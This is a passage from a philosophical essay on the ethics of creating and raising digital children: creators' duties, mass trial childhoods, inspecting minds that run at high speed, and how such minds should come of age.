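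Some philosophers think we have duties only to people who already exist. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) object that a strict version of this view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. They also describe a weaker view, on which we needn't create happy people but have strong reasons not to create people whose lives are not worth living. This weaker view would rule out the worst digital childhoods, but not the one in the example.

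Other philosophers reject the first premise. In 1999 Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who drops gold bars on an island as gifts and breaks somebody's arm with one of them. The injured islander is better off overall but still has a complaint. Shiffrin argues that we may harm people without their consent to save them from something worse, but not just to give them a benefit. Creating a child doesn't save it from anything. But the argument also counts against ordinary parents, because every human life includes some harm.

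Gregory Kavka's 1982 example is closer to the company's plan. A couple who don't want children accept $50,000 to have one and hand it over as a slave. The slave's life will be barely worth living, yet the contract is clearly wrong. Kavka thought the couple were treating the creation of a person merely as a means. James Woodward suggested in 1986 that we can wrong people by creating them knowing we will violate their rights.

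Woodward's suggestion seems the best reply to the company. A child has a claim to responsive care, and the company could pay for it, even though it would rather have no child than do so.

If the creators could have given the same child a better childhood, the second premise is false and the child can make the ordinary complaint that they left it worse off. This will be true of digital children far more often than of human ones, because a couple who wait a year will conceive a different child, while an emulated infant's stored starting state will produce the same infant however long it is kept. Creators who have no suitable carers yet can therefore delay starting the child without replacing it, and the child will not experience the delay.

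The problem remains if a better childhood would require a different mind, such as an artificial learner with another architecture. But even if a different childhood always produces a different adult, the infant whose cries went unanswered would also have existed in the better childhood, where someone would have come.

### Why creation brings duties

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) discusses a cruder version of the company's excuse. In its example, you build a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000, and it costs $10 a month to run. After two years, you decide to shut it down and spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, you tell it to be grateful for the time it has had.

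Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this to a couple who kill their son painlessly on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. Nobody would accept the couple's excuse that he has had eight happy years and that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that people who create a humanlike mind must either support it or send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They must also choose features that won't make it needlessly miserable. Anyone who buys the mind or adopts it from an earlier carer takes on similar duties.

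Schwitzgebel and Garza compare a creator's duties to those of an employer, a parent and a god. An employer's duties are usually too weak. A parent's duties fit best when the creator supports and shapes a mind as it grows, and a god's when the creator controls the mind's whole world. The creators of a digital child would do both. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) extends the argument to artificial life in general, and compares the people who create it to pet owners as well as parents.

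Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, explains why so much control is worrying. He starts by defining vulnerability: you are vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. An emulation could depend on its operator in this way for everything, much as a small child depends on its parents. But an emulation might remain just as dependent in adulthood, and it never agreed to this.

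Chomanski then imagines a genie who makes an offer to a man named Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child. Chomanski thinks Balthasar is permitted to accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. He concludes that whether we may create such digital minds depends mostly on whether institutions can stop people from abusing their power. He favours several competing institutions over one central authority, which fits his definition of vulnerability because a child with several possible protectors is less vulnerable to any one of them.

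*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes the most detailed list of duties. Bostrom and Shulman say that creators must consider the welfare of any AI that has moral status. If an AI can evaluate its own creation, its creators should design and treat it so that it will probably approve of having been created. Creators should also avoid making minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve, because a designer could build in the approval. For the same reason, Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is enough to protect a digital mind, even one as intelligent as a human adult.

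Shulman and Bostrom think governments must regulate the creation of digital minds because firms and states may lack the instincts that make most parents care for their children. One possible rule they mention would require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. For digital children, the bond would need to pay for carers as well as computing, so that there would still be money for a child's care if the company that created it went bankrupt halfway through its childhood.

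All these duties assume that the digital child can benefit or be harmed, which may be hard to establish. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes him as saying that we should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original. An emulated infant would therefore deserve the care we give a human infant, including pain relief. The analogy is less helpful for an artificial learner, which has no original to compare it with.

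Sandberg has also raised the idea of time-rate rights, such as an emulation's right to run at ordinary speed so that it can take part in human society. Robin Hanson, in *Random Rights Are Bad*, replies that limiting people's options usually harms them, so anyone who proposes a limit needs a specific argument for it. This is a good objection to forcing adult emulations to run slowly. But a child doesn't choose its own speed, and slow replies from carers would probably harm an infant, which is the kind of specific argument Hanson asks for. A better rule might forbid running a child faster than its carers can respond.

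### A thousand trial childhoods

Nobody knows how to raise a digital child, so its creators might try many methods and see what works. A thousand childhoods of eighteen years add up to 18,000 subjective years. With enough computers to run them all at once at *s* = 1,000, the creators could finish them in 6.6 days. If 5 percent of the childhoods went badly, fifty children would live through a total of 900 bad subjective years, probably before an ethics committee could meet. Even if welfare depends on clock time, the thousand childhoods would add up to eighteen years of experience.

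A careful experiment could realistically involve a thousand children. Suppose one upbringing harms 10 percent of children and another harms 5 percent. Researchers would need about 430 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. On average, the first upbringing would harm 43 children and the second about 22.

A company might also run many childhoods just to find one outstanding worker. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects employers in an economy of emulations to want trainees whose abilities vary widely, because an employer can keep the best performers and copy them. Young emulations would therefore grow up in varied ways. Hanson is predicting this, not recommending it, and he expects child emulations to be rare.

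An owner who keeps only the most productive child has an incentive to use more extreme upbringings. Suppose the children's later productivity follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of 1,000 children will then score about 149 on average, and the worst about 51. If more extreme upbringings raise the standard deviation to 25 without changing the average, the best will score about 181 and the worst about 19. The owner gains 32 points and loses nothing when the other children do worse.

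The non-identity problem arises again here, because a company that would otherwise have run one childhood can tell the other 999 children that they would not exist without the trial. If all of them started as copies of one infant, the company might add that they are all the same person. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. But after eighteen years of different experiences, these children would no longer be exact copies, and a child in one run would take no comfort from a happy childhood in another.

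The company would also have to decide what to do with the 999 children it didn't want. Schwitzgebel and Garza think killing one of five copies ten minutes after they split seems less tragic than killing someone unique. But teenagers who last shared a memory as newborns are more like siblings than recent copies, so deleting them would be much like killing the nine-year-old to buy a boat.

Storing the unwanted children would be better than deleting them. They wouldn't notice the wait, and someone could restart them when good care was available. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that people could compensate them later. But a company could use storage to postpone its duties for ever, so it would need to set aside money for the children's care before the trial began.

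Creators could also learn from far fewer children by raising them one at a time. At *s* = 1,000, twenty childhoods in a row would take about 131 calendar days, compared with 360 years for human children, and the creators could correct each mistake before raising the next child. Twenty children would be too few to detect a small difference between two upbringings, but enough to reveal a method that harmed half of them.

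If a company runs 1,000 childhoods and shows inspectors one cheerful adult, that adult's approval of its creation is weak evidence about the method. The inspectors would have to ask all 1,000, including those in storage, whether they approve of their creation.

### What the Bucharest trial can justify

In the Bucharest trial, some children got a worse upbringing than others. The usual objection is that a trial should compare two treatments only if experts are uncertain which is better. Most child psychologists already expected young children to do better in families than in orphanages, so critics asked how anyone could justify leaving half the children in orphanages.

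The researchers answered that Bucharest had hardly any foster care, and that many Romanian officials still believed in institutions. The trial created foster places for 68 children who would probably not have had them, and a lottery was a fair way to allocate scarce places. It did not remove any child from a family, and the team let children in usual care leave when a family became available. In 2007 Joseph Millum, who criticized Feinberg's argument about open futures, defended the trial in *Science* with Ezekiel Emanuel.

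This defence is fairly convincing, though it doesn't fully answer the complaint of a child who was randomly assigned to stay in an orphanage. It depends on the researchers not having put the children in orphanages in the first place. The creators of a digital child could not make the same claim. If they assigned half their children to slow or constantly changing carers, they would have caused the neglect as well as created the children.

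A digital trial could still be acceptable if it compared two upbringings its creators had good reason to think equally good, and stopped when one proved worse. The Bucharest defence would also apply if another company had already abandoned a thousand digital infants and a charity could afford carers for only 500. The charity could draw lots to decide which infants got carers, then compare the two groups. But it should first ask whether it could pause the other 500 until it had more money, which nobody could do in Bucharest.

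### Inspecting a childhood that lasts a week

Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need an equivalent of child-protection services, because an owner could mistreat them unseen inside a private computer. If a digital mind ran at high speed, ordinary inspection schedules would be almost useless.

| Speed-up factor *s* | Subjective time between monthly inspections | Monthly inspections in an 18-year childhood | Calendar interval needed for one visit per subjective month |
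|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 216 | 1 month |
| 10 | 10 months | About 22 | 3 days |
| 100 | 8.3 years | About 2 | 7.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 83 years | Usually none | 44 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | Almost never any | 2.6 seconds |

At *s* = 1,000, a monthly inspector would have a 22 percent chance of arriving during any particular childhood. An owner who knew the inspection dates could reduce that chance to zero by running the childhood between visits.

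Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), analyses why people lose control of fast systems. The controllers may be too slow to see what is happening or decide what to do. The parts of a system may also work properly alone but misbehave together, or fail to coordinate in time. All of these could happen to a digital child. An inspector might read a week-old report on a child who has since grown up. Automated carers that each work properly alone might all leave a crying infant to one another, and a human supervisor's order to help might reach them months too late in the child's time.

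Sandberg calls the gap in speed between a system and its controllers a cybernetic gap. He also describes an ethical gap between fast computers and the people who must decide what the computers should aim for. If officials need one calendar day to decide whether a child at *s* = 1,000 should change carers, the child will wait 2.7 subjective years. A faster inspector could close the cybernetic gap, but the ethical gap would remain unless people also let the inspector make the decision.

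Sandberg compares automatic safeguards to the stock-market circuit-breakers that halt trading. Such safeguards work only if they measure the right thing. A rule that paused the simulation whenever an infant cried for ten minutes would cause many false alarms. It would also miss an infant that had stopped crying because nobody ever came. Carers might then stop worrying because the alarm hadn't gone off.

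Pausing the simulation for every inspection would be more reliable, and by the invariance argument, the child wouldn't notice. Suppose the computer stops after each subjective month and can't continue until an inspector has spent an hour checking on the child. The 216 inspections add nine calendar days, so a childhood at *s* = 1,000 takes about 15.6 days instead of 6.6. The average speed-up is still about 420, so the inspections wouldn't be an unreasonable burden on the owner.

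Inspectors would also need to see the child's life at a speed they could follow. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that designers should make humanlike AIs provoke emotional reactions that fit their real moral status. A fast child could not provoke such reactions without help from software, because a minute of screaming at *s* = 1,000 lasts 0.06 calendar seconds. Slowed recordings would solve this, but nobody could watch all of the roughly 90,000 hours that a child spends awake. An inspector who watched 300 of those hours at random would have a 95 percent chance of seeing mistreatment if it occurred in 1 percent of the 90,000, but would almost certainly miss a single terrible hour.

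A digital inspector could run as fast as the child and examine far more of its life. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such an inspector could have full access to a private computer, report any crime, and then discard its memories to protect the occupants' privacy. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. But the inspector would run on the owner's computer, so someone would still have to check that the owner hadn't altered it or shown it a false simulation. If the inspector were itself a digital mind, its makers would have duties to it too.

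### When a digital child comes of age

Most countries give people the rights of an adult at eighteen, partly because a birthday is easy to check and hard to fake. A digital child could experience several years in one calendar year, so the law would have to decide whether to measure its age in calendar time or in the time it has experienced.

Calendar age would be a terrible way to decide when a fast child becomes an adult. If the threshold were 18 calendar years, a child running at *s* = 1,000 would remain a minor for 18,000 subjective years. A slow or paused child could come of age too early. One who spent seventeen calendar years in storage could become an adult after only one year of life.

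Subjective years are a much better measure of age than calendar years for an emulation that develops at the usual human rate. But if a rollback returns a sixteen-year-old to a checkpoint from age ten, it has the abilities and memories of a ten-year-old again. Counting only the years it remembers would let an owner keep it a minor for ever through repeated rollbacks, while counting every year it has lived would eventually give a ten-year-old the rights of an adult. It would be better to count the remembered years and strictly limit rollbacks.

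Subjective years are also a poor measure of maturity in an artificial learner, which might be competent after two years or still immature after forty. A test of competence seems fairer, and human law already uses one in some cases. Since the *Gillick* case of 1985, children under sixteen in England have been able to consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough.

A test is dangerous when the people who set it benefit from the result. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting. The owner of a digital child could make a test too hard so as to keep control of the child, or too easy so that the child could sign a valid work contract. The test might also measure the wrong abilities. The children in the nurseries Tizard studied had normal intelligence scores, but many had not formed a close relationship with any adult. A digital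 child like them might sign whatever a friendly stranger offered.

The safest rule would probably combine a subjective age with an independent test of competence. An emulation would come of age after eighteen remembered years, and could gain particular rights earlier by showing that it understood them. An artificial learner would have to pass the test, but its owner would have to pay for an advocate and regular retests. After a fixed number of subjective years, the owner would have to prove that the learner was still incompetent.

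Some rights also affect people outside the simulation, so calendar time may matter too. If every digital child could vote at eighteen subjective years, a company could produce a thousand new voters in a week, all raised to agree with it. Bostrom and Shulman say society would have to restrict the mass production of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote. A waiting period for voting might be reasonable, but it would not justify keeping the new adults under their creator's control in the meantime. Work contracts could also have a waiting period of thirty calendar days, during which the young adult would run at ordinary speed so that it could talk to outsiders before it was bound.

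Adult status would mean little to a digital mind if its former owner could still pause it, edit it or switch it off. In Chomanski's terms, the mind would be as vulnerable as on its first day. Its creators would therefore owe it the right to move to another host, enough money to pay for the move and its first years there, and the deletion of any copies it didn't want them to keep.
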